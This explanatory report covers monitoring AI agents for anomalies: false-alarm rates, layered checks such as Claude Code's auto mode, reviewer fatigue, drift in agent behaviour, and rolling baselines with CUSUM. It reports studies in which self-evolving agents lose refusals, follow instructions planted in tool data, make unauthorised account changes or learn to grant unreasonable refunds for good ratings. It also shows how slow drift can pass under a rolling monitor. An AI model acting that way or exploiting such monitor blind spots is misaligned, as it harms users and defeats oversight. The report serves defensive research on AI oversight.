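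Later work has only partly answered the objection. Erbacher asks researchers to study false positives as closely as they study detected attacks, including what kinds there are and how easily software could filter them out. According to Erbacher, nobody has tested the common assumption in the field that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance.

Some newer systems judge actions by criteria much more closely tied to harm and permission, rather than by how unusual the actions are. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, checks the agent's actions before they run. It aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, and it considers whether an action fits what the user asked for, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An agent's new habit would not trigger such a check just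 by being new, but the check requires information about what the user wanted.

### Adding a second check

A company can also keep a sensitive first monitor and run a second check on its alarms. Suppose the second check lets through 95% of true alarms and 5% of false ones. Each month, 1.88 of the 1.98 true alarms and 10 of the 200 false ones remain. Precision rises from 1% to about 16%, and the reviewer gets 12 alarms a month instead of 202. The two checks together catch 94% of harmful sessions, down from 99% with the first monitor alone.

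Auto mode works in much the same way. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* describes a fast first stage that tends to block too much, and a slower second stage that reasons only about the actions the first flags. gu-log (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real tool calls, the false-positive rate was 8.5% for the first stage and 0.4% for both together. The second stage therefore still blocked about 5% of the actions the first had wrongly flagged, as in the example. It also dismissed some correct alarms. On 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, the first stage missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the miss rate is much less certain than the false-positive rate.

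These rates are for single tool calls, and a session contains several. If errors are independent from one call to the next, a rate of 0.4% per call would affect about 2.4% of six-call sessions and 4.7% of twelve-call sessions. An agent that learns to take more steps will therefore set off more false alarms per session, even if each step looks as normal as before. False alarms are less of a problem for auto mode than for a monitor that sends every alarm to a person. Anthropic says that after a block the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user, and that the system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

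The invoice company's improvement to 16% depends on an assumption about the second check. If the company measured the 5% on ordinary harmless sessions, the figure applies to the first monitor's false alarms only if the two checks make their errors independently. They may well not. Both read the same trace, and a session that looks strange to one will often look strange to the other. (Anthropic ran both stages on the same tool calls, so its figures already include any such overlap.)

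For example, half of the 200 false alarms might come from the new tax-code tool. If the second check is a language model whose instructions don't mention the tool, it might send the reviewer half of those alarms and 5% of the rest. The reviewer would then get 55 false alarms instead of 10, and precision would be about 3%.

The checks can also miss the same attacks. As with Google's layered product, a second check that is run only on flagged sessions can't catch a bank-change fraud that the first monitor missed. A second check that uses different information is more likely to make different errors. For example, a clerk could call the supplier on a number already on file, or software could look up whether the company had recently given the agent a new tool.

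The second check is often a person, and people miss more dangerous requests as they review more of them. In an experiment reported by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task and approved or rejected the agent's requests to run commands. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

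Anthropic was comparing people with its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. A security analyst investigating an alarm also has more reason to be suspicious than a programmer who wants to finish a task. But the decline over a session is the sort of evidence Axelsson could not find in 2000, and it fits the prediction that frequent false alarms teach people to ignore real ones.

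### Alarms from agents at work

Companies have begun to publish figures on the alarms that real agents cause. The security company Intezer reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many organisations in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026). About 73,000 of the alerts, or 0.43%, involved AI tools and agents, and the monthly number of these AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Intezer classified 94.1% of them as noise, 5.8% as genuine security risks and 0.02% as real attacks.

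The precision of these alerts depends on what counts as harmful. Only about 15 alerts, or 0.02%, were for attacks, but precision rises to nearly 6% if risks count too. The risks included agents that ran with their permission prompts switched off, and one that copied every password stored on a Mac to a temporary file to read a single one. These cases involved no attacker, but a company would probably want to know about them. Fishbein found no confirmed attack by an organisation's own agent. The attacks were mainly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait.

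Intezer has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells software that sorts alerts automatically. Most of the noise also came from detection rules that security companies wrote before AI agents existed, and few of those rules would have had a baseline for any particular agent. The genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop app set off a ransomware warning. At one customer, a single rule produced 55% of critical alerts because a coding agent was setting up its working environment. The 94.1% is therefore better evidence of what happens when agents work under rules made for people than of how well a baseline built from an agent's own traces would do. It isn't a false-positive rate either, since Fishbein doesn't report how many harmless actions raised no alert.

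The security company CrowdStrike shows how much filtering a large monitoring service needs. It processes more than seven trillion events a day and reduces them to about 14 million leads for further analysis, according to SecurityBrief US. Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026) reports that about 36,000 alerts a year reach customers, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads.

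Agents add to the load, but how much they add is unclear. SecurityBrief US reports that they trigger 2.5 times more detections than human users, while CrowdStrike (2026) says that leads from agents grew at 2.5 times the rate of leads from people. The second figure is a growth rate, so leads from agents could still be a small share of the total.

### When there are too many alarms

Security teams often have more alarms than they can review. The vendor Vectra AI surveyed 1,450 security staff and found that organisations received an average of 2,992 alerts a day and left 63% of them unaddressed (TechIntelPro, *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap*, 2026).

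If the invoice company left 63% of its alarms unread at random, precision would stay at 1%, but the reviewer would see 0.73 harmful sessions a month instead of 1.98. Teams usually skip the alarms that look least serious. This is better than skipping at random, but it effectively raises the threshold while the monitor's settings still show the old one.

Cyber Jack writes in *Enterprises Are Still Training Themselves to Miss Real Cyberattacks* that many teams ignore low-severity alerts by design. Intezer analysed more than 25 million alerts for *Alert fatigue is costing you* (2026) and found that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert labelled low-severity or informational. It estimates that an organisation with 450,000 alerts a year would leave about 50 real threats uninvestigated. These figures support the case for Intezer's own product, but it is plausible that some real attacks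 are labelled low-severity, because an attacker who imitates normal work will tend to get a low score.

Teams also suppress alarms by setting software to close certain kinds automatically. Much of this is sensible, and Fishbein's first recommendation is to adjust the old rules that produce the most noise. But in Fishbein's data, the software judged 79.8% of the AI-related alerts benign and suppressed 81.7%. It therefore closed at least 1.9% of them, or about 1,400 alerts, without judging them benign.

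Suppressing alarms changes what counts as normal in practice, even if the baseline stays the same. Suppose the invoice company's reviewer gets tired of the tax-code alarms and suppresses every alarm from sessions that use the tax-code tool. The baseline still describes sessions of about 6 calls, but an agent can now make 40 calls, or export the whole supplier list, without the reviewer seeing an alarm, as long as it also checks a tax code. Someone who inspected only the baseline would think the monitor was much stricter than it is.

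Users of Claude Code have done something similar with permission prompts, 97% of which they approve. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode now suspends the broadest rules while it runs, because they would let commands skip its checks.

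## How legitimate learning changes what the monitor sees

When the invoice agents began checking tax codes, they were doing what the company wanted. This was legitimate learning, a lasting change in behaviour caused by an update the operator permits. But a permitted update can still have harmful effects. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, agents that learned from ordinary work also became more likely to cause harm.

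### The four parts of an agent

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), a survey, divides an agent into four parts that can change: the weights of its language model (the numbers set by training), its memory, its tools and its workflows. Tools here include skills, which are procedures the agent can reuse. A workflow determines the order of steps and, if several agents work together, which agent does what.

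The survey describes learning as a cycle. The agent acts, leaving a trace, and gets feedback. An update mechanism uses the trace and feedback to propose changes. A selection step then picks at most one change, based on how useful it seems and whether it is permitted. If the agent commits a change, later sessions run on the new version.

Suppose an invoice agent pays a supplier late because it waited for a clerk to confirm a freight charge, and the supplier complains. The agent could write a note that this supplier always bills freight separately, or a note that freight charges never need confirming. Either would have prevented the delay, but the second would also let a fraudster add a false freight charge to an invoice. Chen and colleagues warn about selecting updates based on success on one task. Such success is evidence that an update is useful, but it doesn't justify applying the update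 everywhere.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-evolving agent more narrowly, as one that uses feedback to guide its changes, keeps them across sessions, and makes them without a person approving each one. An agent that simply saves everything it reads does not qualify, but a monitor still has to deal with it because its notes can alter its behaviour. Lin and colleagues also point out that a company can undo an edit to text but can't precisely reverse a change to the weights.

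Each kind of update tends to affect the trace differently:

| Part | Example at the invoice company | Likely effect on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A note about one supplier's freight charges | Fewer look-ups, or a different value in one argument |
| Tools and skills | A tool for checking tax codes | New tool names and more calls |
| Workflow | Two checks of the purchase order instead of one | A new order of calls, or repeated calls |
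| Weights | Further training on past invoices | Almost anything, including the choice of tools and the wording of emails |

Changes in memory can be the hardest to notice. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* gave eight models professional tasks, with memories that contained irrelevant personal preferences. For example, a user's habit of skimming novels should not affect how thoroughly an agent checks a product catalogue. Depending on the model, 38% to 83% of the critical settings changed for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. With a copy of a real GitHub tool, a preference for simplicity changed "update" to "delete". A monitor that tracked only the number or order of tool calls would not have detected this change. The researchers refined their scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these rates describe a worst case.

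Changes to skills are often easier to see. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files that tell coding agents how a project works, and found that 55% of revisions changed a rule or procedure. When a revision added a rule, such as to run a certain command, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action 19 percentage points more often. The test requests all needed the rule, so the effect on normal work would be smaller. Still, one added line can lead an agent to regularly make calls that were rare in the baseline.

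### Changes the agent did not make

An agent's traces can also change when it has learned nothing. It may get different work, as in the yearly audit, or the company may replace the agent's language model.

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 traces from coding agents. With the same surrounding software, GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions per task and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to extra-high increased its average from 24.2 to 43.4. Behaviour also varied with the software, as Claude Opus 4.7 used a built-in tool for 5.5% of its file reads in a generic set-up and 90.5% in Claude Code.

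An agent's baseline therefore partly reflects its model and software. Badertdinov and Golubev could identify the right combination of model, software and settings from 111 candidates 85% of the time, using a profile of how an agent searched, edited and tested code. The traces came from different code repositories than the reference profiles did, although differences in the mix of tasks may have made identification easier. If a company changes the model, its monitor may react as if a different agent had taken over.

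Companies don't always know that a model has changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a single case in which an effect appeared in all eight runs of an experiment in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June. Both batches used the same dated version of GPT-4o, so the researchers concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

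Even when reviewers know about an update, they may not know which sessions to check. A new model can do better on average but worse on particular questions, and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal that predicted which ones. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent after a model change until it has a new baseline.

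Tools can change too. In an experiment in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol prepared tool calls that left out the recipient, which at the time meant the tool would use a safe default. While the calls waited for permission, an update changed that default. All 12 delayed calls then had an effect the model had not chosen. The agent's behaviour was the same as before, so a monitor comparing its calls and arguments with a baseline would not have detected the change.

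An agent may also carry old habits over to a new version of a tool. *Experience Rot* (2026) tests this with a calendar, a task list and a mail client that change without notice.

A trace alone often isn't enough to tell why an agent's behavior changed. If the invoice agents suddenly make half as many calls, they may be running a more efficient model, or they may have learned a good shortcut or stopped checking purchase orders.

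### An audit of banking agents

*Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (Li and Zhu, August 2026) comes close to isolating the effects of legitimate learning. Li and Zhu let agents in a simulated bank learn only from harmless tasks, then tested them on harmless tasks and on attacks. The attacks planted instructions in the data that the banking tools return, so the instructions could reach an agent only if it read that data.

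Before running any model, Li and Zhu checked the benchmark's own grading rules. Four of the 16 accepted wrong results, including one that approved everything. They repaired three and dropped the fourth, leaving 15 task types.

An agent that had not learned anything worked through two versions of each of 11 of these task types. Li and Zhu then gave its 22 traces to three learning methods. SkillOpt edits a document of instructions and uses the new version only if it passes a validation test. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) extracts reusable procedures from successful traces. ReasoningBank writes down lessons from successes and failures, then retrieves the lessons from the most similar past task.

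Before opening the test tasks, Li and Zhu froze everything the agents had learned. They repeated the process three times and called each repetition a lineage. This gave 135 harmless test sessions and about 400 attacked ones for each method. In the table, the first column of results comes from the harmless sessions and the others come from the attacked ones.

| Agent | Tasks done correctly | Agent met planted text | Attack succeeded | Unauthorised account change |
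|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 74.1% | 82.0% | 49.6% | 58.3% |
| SkillOpt | 83.7% | 94.3% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| ReasoningBank | 85.9% | 80.2% | 47.4% | 59.5% |
| AWM, original format | 31.9% | 29.9% | 19.5% | 21.7% |
| AWM, format corrected | 75.6% | 90.9% | 57.5% | 71.4% |

SkillOpt's instructions encouraged the agent to inspect the transaction history and any referenced files before acting. The share of attacked sessions with a read call rose from 86.7% to 97.0%, and the average number of tool calls rose from 3.17 to 3.75. These extra checks are sensible, but they also exposed the agent to planted text more often. Li and Zhu did not test each edit separately, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

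No attack succeeded unless the agent had met the planted text. The overall success rate is therefore the contact rate multiplied by the success rate after contact:

No learning: 0.820 × 0.605 = 0.496

SkillOpt: 0.943 × 0.562 = 0.530

With SkillOpt, the agent was slightly less likely to follow a planted instruction once it had encountered one. If the encounter rate had stayed at 82%, the attack success rate would have fallen to about 46%.

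Unauthorised changes to accounts rose by 10.2 percentage points, while attack success rose by 3.4. These changes include harm the attacker wasn't aiming for, such as a payment to the wrong person. SkillOpt also made the agent worse at some ordinary tasks. With it, the agent got 23 test sessions right that it had got wrong without learning, but got 10 wrong that it had previously got right.

ReasoningBank improved ordinary work more than SkillOpt did, without the rise in contact. So an agent can become more useful without becoming more exposed, depending on what it learns. Unauthorised changes were still slightly more common with ReasoningBank than with no learning.

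SkillOpt increased correct work, contact and unauthorised changes in all three lineages, but unauthorised changes rose by only 0.7 points in one and by 17.8 in another. Attack success rose in two lineages and fell by 7.4 points in the third, so the overall rise in attack success is weak evidence.

The audit used one small model, Qwen 3.7 Flash, one simulated bank and a single round of learning. Li and Zhu also gave SkillOpt's instructions to a second model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Without the instructions, DeepSeek had already encountered the planted text in all 135 attacked sessions, so contact could not rise.

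Tool calls rose by 18% under SkillOpt. Li and Zhu did not run an anomaly monitor, but a similar rise at the invoice company would take the average session from 6 calls to 7.1. If the spread stayed the same and the monitor still raised an alarm at 11 calls, the false-positive rate would rise from 0.135% to about 1.2%, or from 270 false alarms a month to about 2,300. A reviewer could correctly dismiss every one of them and still not notice that the agents now read more text written by outsiders.

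### Experience that weakens refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues introduced the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that unintentionally leads to undesirable or harmful results. They found it in all four parts of an agent.

To test memory, researchers had a coding agent work on software problems for three rounds and write down strategies. When they then asked it for harmful code, its refusal rate had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code had risen from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

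In a test of workflows, software adjusted an agent's steps over 20 rounds to improve its programming. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow looked harmless, as it generated three answers and combined them into one. But it could favour the most detailed answer, which may be the most harmful one if the request is malicious.

In the test of tools, agents worked on 25 pairs of tasks. An agent might write a tool to unpack an archive in the first task, then reuse it in the second on an archive that could contain a dangerous file path. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. Some tools were flawed from the start. In other cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks.

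When models updated their weights by training on tasks they had generated themselves, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. The decline was more sudden in a simulated customer service agent that learned through memory. It stayed stable at first, then became much less safe at round 60 of 100, although this timing is approximate because Shao and colleagues tested it with only ten questions every ten rounds. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The session that caused the decline could have looked like good service to a monitor, because the customer got a refund and was satisfied.

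Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a similar effect in all seven models they tested, even though the agents learned only from harmless tasks. On a test of harmful requests to web-browsing agents, GPT-4o behaved unsafely in 37% of cases without experience and 51% with it. To check whether the longer prompts were causing the increase, the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, and the rate was 38%.

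Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that an agent learns from harmless tasks how to get things done, but not when to stop. When the agents' experience also included refusals, they behaved more safely but turned down more harmless requests.

ReasoningBank made agents less safe in Zhao and colleagues' tests but did not increase attack success in Li and Zhu's. The two studies used different models and tested different threats. Zhao and colleagues mostly tested harmful requests from the user, while Li and Zhu planted instructions in data. A learning method that passes one of these tests may still fail the other.

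A fall in refusals would be very hard to see in ordinary traces, because an agent can only refuse a harmful request if someone makes one. Suppose both of the invoice company's harmful sessions each month begin with a request that the agent should refuse. If the refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, the agent would refuse about one request a month instead of two, and the other 199,998 sessions could look the same.

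### Harmful lessons in a personal assistant

An agent can also misapply a lesson when nobody is attacking it or asking for anything harmful. In September 2026, *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues) tested this with a personal assistant that had access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records.

Das and colleagues built 48 sequences, each with five tasks to learn from and five safety tests. For example, an agent might learn to combine details from several records for a medical appointment, then get a request from an employer that called for far less information. Depending on the sequence, the agent could rewrite its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. The researchers switched learning off for the safety tests and ran the same tests on a matching agent that had never learned. They used three models: Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

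In the safety tests, the learning agents completed 47.2% of tasks and the matching agents 35.7%. The learning agents also had 316 safety failures in 720 tests, while the matching agents had none. That zero is largely due to how the tests were designed, because the software had repeatedly rewritten the tasks to find cases where the learning agent failed and the matching agent stayed safe.

A fairer comparison uses all 3,435 attempts that each kind of agent made during the search. The learning agents failed in 1,105 of them (32%) and the others in 833 (24%). Learning still made failures more common, but by 8 percentage points instead of 44. The search was designed to find failures, so neither percentage is the failure rate to expect in ordinary use.

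Changes to tools led to failures in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for changes to instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request. In a later trace, this might be visible only as a missing optional argument.

Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning. They trained it on labelled examples of risky reasoning, so it is not an anomaly monitor. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones, or 9.7%. At the invoice company, that rate would mean about 19,400 false alarms a month. The monitor caught only 54.8% of failures that came from tools, because the reasoning can be sound when the fault is inside the tool.

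### The size of a change and its harm

In these studies, some large changes in behaviour did little harm and some small ones did much more, so a deviation score can be a poor guide to risk.

The biggest change in the banking audit came from AWM in its original format. The average number of tool calls fell from 2.97 to 1.05 across harmless and attacked sessions. The agent also made the fewest unauthorised account changes of any in the audit, mainly because it did so little. AWM's procedures came with text tags from another system, and in 380 of 540 sessions the agent wrote out an action as text and called no tool.

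Li and Zhu then removed the tags but kept the rest of the procedures. The average rose to 3.34 calls, much closer to the average for the agent without learning, but unauthorised changes rose from 21.7% to 71.4%, the highest rate in the audit. A monitor that scored agents by how far their call counts had moved would have ranked the tagged version as more suspicious, even though it was less harmful.

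Large changes in how an agent works can also make little difference to its results. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of coding agents that ran in the same software and solved almost the same share of problems. Every pair differed clearly on at least two of six measures of how they worked, such as the number of actions and how often they ran tests. When the researchers split a single agent's runs in half and compared the halves, they found such differences only 6.4% of the time. They measured success but not harm.

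At the other extreme, the agent's behaviour changed by only one argument when "update" became "delete", and did not change at all when the delayed calls went wrong. In Das and colleagues' study, most features of the agents' reasoning stayed the same after learning, but the share of reasoning traces in which the agent kept an unsupported claim rose from 43.3% to 69.6%.

None of these studies measured an anomaly monitor or compared each session's deviation score with the harm done, so large deviations might still be somewhat more dangerous on average. Some of the cases were also designed to produce failures. The evidence does support a narrower conclusion, that the size of a deviation alone does not prove a session safe or harmful.

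The kind of change seems to be more informative than its size. Under SkillOpt, a rise of about half a tool call per session meant little by itself, but the extra calls read data that an attacker could write to. Li and Zhu recommend directly measuring contact with such data and unauthorised account changes. *DriftGuard* (2026) similarly scores memories' effect on the agent's next action separately from their effect on the outcome.

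*RADE* (2026) suggests running two versions of an agent on the same requests and counting how often they choose different types of outcome, such as answering, refusing or asking a person. A difference is only a reason to look at the request, since the new version may be better. The measure also misses changes within a type. If the old version of an invoice agent pays a supplier and the new version pays a fraudster, the measure counts no difference because both chose to pay.

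## Updating the baseline as behaviour drifts

A baseline from January goes out of date as the invoice agents gain tools, notes and new versions of their model. The security team can rebuild the baseline by hand after every change, or use a rolling baseline, which the monitor recomputes from recent behaviour. A rolling baseline saves work and prevents many false alarms, but it adjusts to behaviour that is slowly getting worse.

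### A change in the data or in what they mean

Researchers call this problem concept drift. The data change over time, or what they mean changes, and a model built earlier no longer fits.

To define it formally, let x be the features of a session, such as the number of tool calls, and let y be whether the session is harmless or harmful. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, measure drift as a change over time in P(x, y), the probability of each combination of the two. It has two parts:

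P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how common sessions with those features are, and P(y | x) is the chance that such a session is harmful (or harmless). A change in P(x) alone is virtual drift. For example, if more suppliers start to bill freight separately, long sessions become more common but no more dangerous. A change in P(y | x) is real drift. If a fraudster takes over a supplier's bank account on Monday night, a payment that was harmless on Monday is harmful on Tuesday, although the traces are identical.

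An anomaly monitor measures only x, so real drift can leave every deviation score unchanged. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about network traffic. It also defines drift without using y, so that data are drifting if they depend statistically on time. By that definition, the invoice agents have drifted if a trace helps someone guess which month it comes from.

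Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, set virtual drift aside on the grounds that it does not make a detector perform worse. This is more plausible for a detector that has learned to separate harmful sessions from harmless ones than for a baseline of normal behaviour, which is a model of P(x) and so becomes out of date under virtual drift too. The tax-code tool, for example, only made harmless 12-call sessions more common, but this still caused many false alarms.

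Drift can also be sudden, gradual or recurring. It is sudden if the company gives every invoice agent the tax-code tool on the same day. It is gradual if one more of the 20 copies gets the tool each week, so short and long sessions occur side by side and the short ones become rarer. It is recurring if the same change keeps coming back, as with the month-end rush. Behaviour can also creep, for example if each day's sessions take slightly more calls than the previous day's as the agents' notes grow.

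Security researchers studied drift in people long before they studied it in agents. *Approaches to Online Learning and Concept Drift for User Identification* (Lane and Brodley, 1998) describes a system that learned a computer user's habits to notice when someone else was using the account. The system had examples only of the real user, whose habits changed over time. Lane and Brodley measured the direction and size of the drift, then used the result to decide how to adjust the system and which past examples to keep. People who monitor learning agents face the same decisions.

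### Windows and forgetting

The simplest rolling baseline uses a window of fixed length. Each day the monitor recomputes the average and standard deviation from the last 30 days. After a sudden change, the window contains both old and new behaviour for 30 days, and then only the new. It also leaves out rare events that happened before the window began, such as last year's audit.

The choice of reference days can greatly affect the number of false alarms. In *METANOIA*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested KAIROS, an intrusion detector that uses a few reference days to work out which programs and files are rare. It wrongly flagged one period of activity when the reference days were 3 to 5 April, and 95 periods when they were 2 to 4 April.

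Exponential forgetting has no cut-off date. The monitor stores a baseline value b and moves it part of the way towards each day's value x:

b' = b + a(x − b)

Here b' is the new baseline, and a, which is between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap that the update closes. With a = 0.05, a day's behaviour makes up 5% of the baseline at first and 4.75% a day later. After two weeks, it has about half its original weight.

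Suppose every invoice session jumps from 6 calls to 12, a gap of 4 standard deviations on the first day. The gap then shrinks by 5% a day, to 3.8, 3.61 and so on. On the seventh day it falls below the threshold of 3, and the alarms stop even if nobody has reviewed them.

### The lag of a rolling baseline

Creeping behaviour may never raise an alarm at all. Suppose behaviour moves by d standard deviations a day, and let g be the gap between today's behaviour and the baseline. The update closes a share a of the gap and leaves (1 − a)g. By the next day, behaviour has moved by another d, so the new gap is:

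g' = (1 − a)g + d

The gap stops changing when g' equals g. Then ag = d, or:

g = d / a

If the gap starts at zero, it rises towards d/a and never passes it. The monitor therefore raises no alarm as long as d is less than a times the threshold.

With a = 0.05 and a threshold of 3, that limit is 0.15 standard deviations a day. If behaviour drifts by 0.14 a day, its gap from the baseline levels off at 2.8, so the monitor never raises an alarm. After 90 days, behaviour has moved 12.6 standard deviations, which takes the invoice agents from 6 calls a session to almost 25. If the monitor had kept January's baseline, it would have raised an alarm on day 22.

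A fixed window lags in the same way. The data in a 30-day window is 15.5 days old on average, so a drift of 0.14 standard deviations a day leaves the baseline about 2.2 standard deviations behind current behaviour.

The derivation assumes that every session on a given day has the same number of calls. Real sessions vary, and if they follow a bell curve around the day's average, a gap of 2.8 puts about 42% of them above the threshold, which nobody would overlook. But slower drift could still pass unnoticed. At 0.01 standard deviations a day, the gap settles at 0.2 and false alarms rise from 270 a month to about 510. A busy team might attribute the extra alarms to the workload, while behaviour moves 3.65 standard deviations in a year.

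The derivation also assumes a fixed standard deviation, which makes the monitor stricter than one that updates both numbers. Exponential forgetting can update the variance v, the square of the standard deviation, like this:

v' = (1 − a)(v + a(x − b)²)

Under steady drift without noise, v settles at (1 − a)(d/a)². The deviation score is the gap d/a divided by the square root of v, which comes to 1/√(1 − a), or about 1.03 when a = 0.05. The drift speed d cancels out, so steady drift at any speed eventually gets the same score, though fast drift may raise alarms at first, before the standard deviation has grown.

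### Adding up small deviations

A change detector can catch drift that never produces an extreme value. One of the oldest is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Each day, the monitor works out how many standard deviations z the day's average lies above the baseline. It subtracts a small allowance k for ordinary variation and adds the rest to a running total S:

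S' = max(0, S + z − k)

The monitor resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and raises an alarm if it passes a limit h. A second total can track changes in the other direction.

If sessions lengthen from 6 calls to 7.5 and stay there, each day is 1 standard deviation above a frozen baseline, so a threshold of 3 standard deviations would never catch the change. CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 adds 0.5 a day and raises an alarm on day 11, when its total first exceeds 5.

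It also catches the drift of 0.14 a day. Against the frozen baseline, the total passes 5 on day 12, ten days before the simple threshold is crossed. Even against the rolling baseline, the total passes 5 on day 14, because the gaps add up although none of them reaches 3. A drift can avoid detection against the rolling baseline only if the gap settles at 0.5 or less, which limits the drift to 0.025 standard deviations a day, or 2.25 in 90 days.

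But CUSUM shows only that behaviour has changed, so the monitor needs some other way to decide which changes belong in the baseline.

### Labelling a sample of new behaviour

Han and colleagues' system, OWAD, leaves that decision to people. It works with detectors trained only on normal data and from time to time compares a new batch of data with an older one.

OWAD first converts the detector's raw scores into ranks among the old data, so that 0.8 means a higher score than 80% of the old examples. It makes one histogram of the ranks for the old data and another for the new data, then measures how much they differ. It then runs a permutation test, which mixes the old and new data, splits them at random many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large. If this happens in less than 5% of the splits, OWAD reports that normal behaviour has shifted.

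Next, OWAD looks for a small set of new examples that, together with old examples that still fit, reproduces the new histogram. People label the new examples and remove any anomalies. OWAD then retrains the detector on the rest. To stop the detector from forgetting old behaviour that still applies, OWAD penalises changes to the parts of the neural network that matter most for that behaviour.

Han and colleagues tested OWAD on ten years of network traffic from decoy computers, 214 days of logs from a supercomputer, and 58 days of logins at a US national laboratory. On the supercomputer logs, people could label up to 30% of the new data. By the third test period, a detector updated once, in the first period, raised 2,519 false alarms and missed 35 anomalies, compared with 6,585 and 39 for a detector that was never updated. OWAD needed fewer labels for the other two datasets, about 10% of the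 new network traffic and 5% of the new logins.

In an 18-week trial on logs from a Chinese electricity company, three of the more than 20 devices had false alarms.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No shift detected |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

Device B drifted gradually as its number of users changed. Device C changed suddenly when a system update altered the order in which its services started. A new tool or a growing workload would cause similar changes in an agent. Updating the detectors removed most of the false alarms that these shifts caused on devices B and C. On device A, however, false alarms rose more than fivefold, and OWAD detected no shift. The company had no record of real attacks in the logs, so the trial could not show whether the updated detectors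 would miss any.

An operator took about half an hour to label some 200 log entries for one device. Agent traces would take longer to label, about 17 hours for 200 traces at the rate Erbacher assumed for reviewing alarms (12 an hour).

OWAD allows for harmful new data but relies on people to recognise it. A reviewer could easily approve the bank-change fraud. Han and colleagues left the effects of attacks and wrong labels to future work.

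*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) describes a detector that predicts the labels itself instead of getting them from people. On three network datasets, it improved on OWAD's F1 by up to 11.72%. But it must first learn from labelled attacks, and if it labels a new kind of attack as normal traffic, it will train on that error.

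### Learning from behaviour that seems unsuspicious

METANOIA, built by Ying and colleagues, also works without human labels. It monitors a computer for long-running intrusions by recording which programs start other programs, read or write files, and exchange data with network addresses. In each 15-minute window, a neural network predicts the type of every event. A program counts as anomalous if it takes part in an event whose prediction error is more than two standard deviations above the window's average.

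Before raising an alarm over an anomaly, METANOIA checks how suspicious the program is on a scale from 0 to 1. Network connections start at 1, and files and programs at 0. Suspicion spreads when a program reads from a suspicious source or writes to a file, and it shrinks by 5% at each step. If an anomalous program's suspicion is below 0.5, METANOIA treats its behaviour as new but harmless and adds the program to a pool that helps the network retain such behaviour. Otherwise, the program stays out of the pool and goes through further checks that may lead to an alarm. METANOIA updates the network only when it finds something new to add to the pool.

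The researchers used six datasets of simulated attacks made for DARPA, each covering about six to ten days. A version that kept learning without these safeguards had an average precision of 1.8%. The full system, METANOIA, reached 43% and caught 95% of the periods that contained an attack, compared with 33% and 66% for KAIROS. More than half of METANOIA's alarms were still false, but the comparison shows how badly continuous learning can work when nothing controls what the detector learns.

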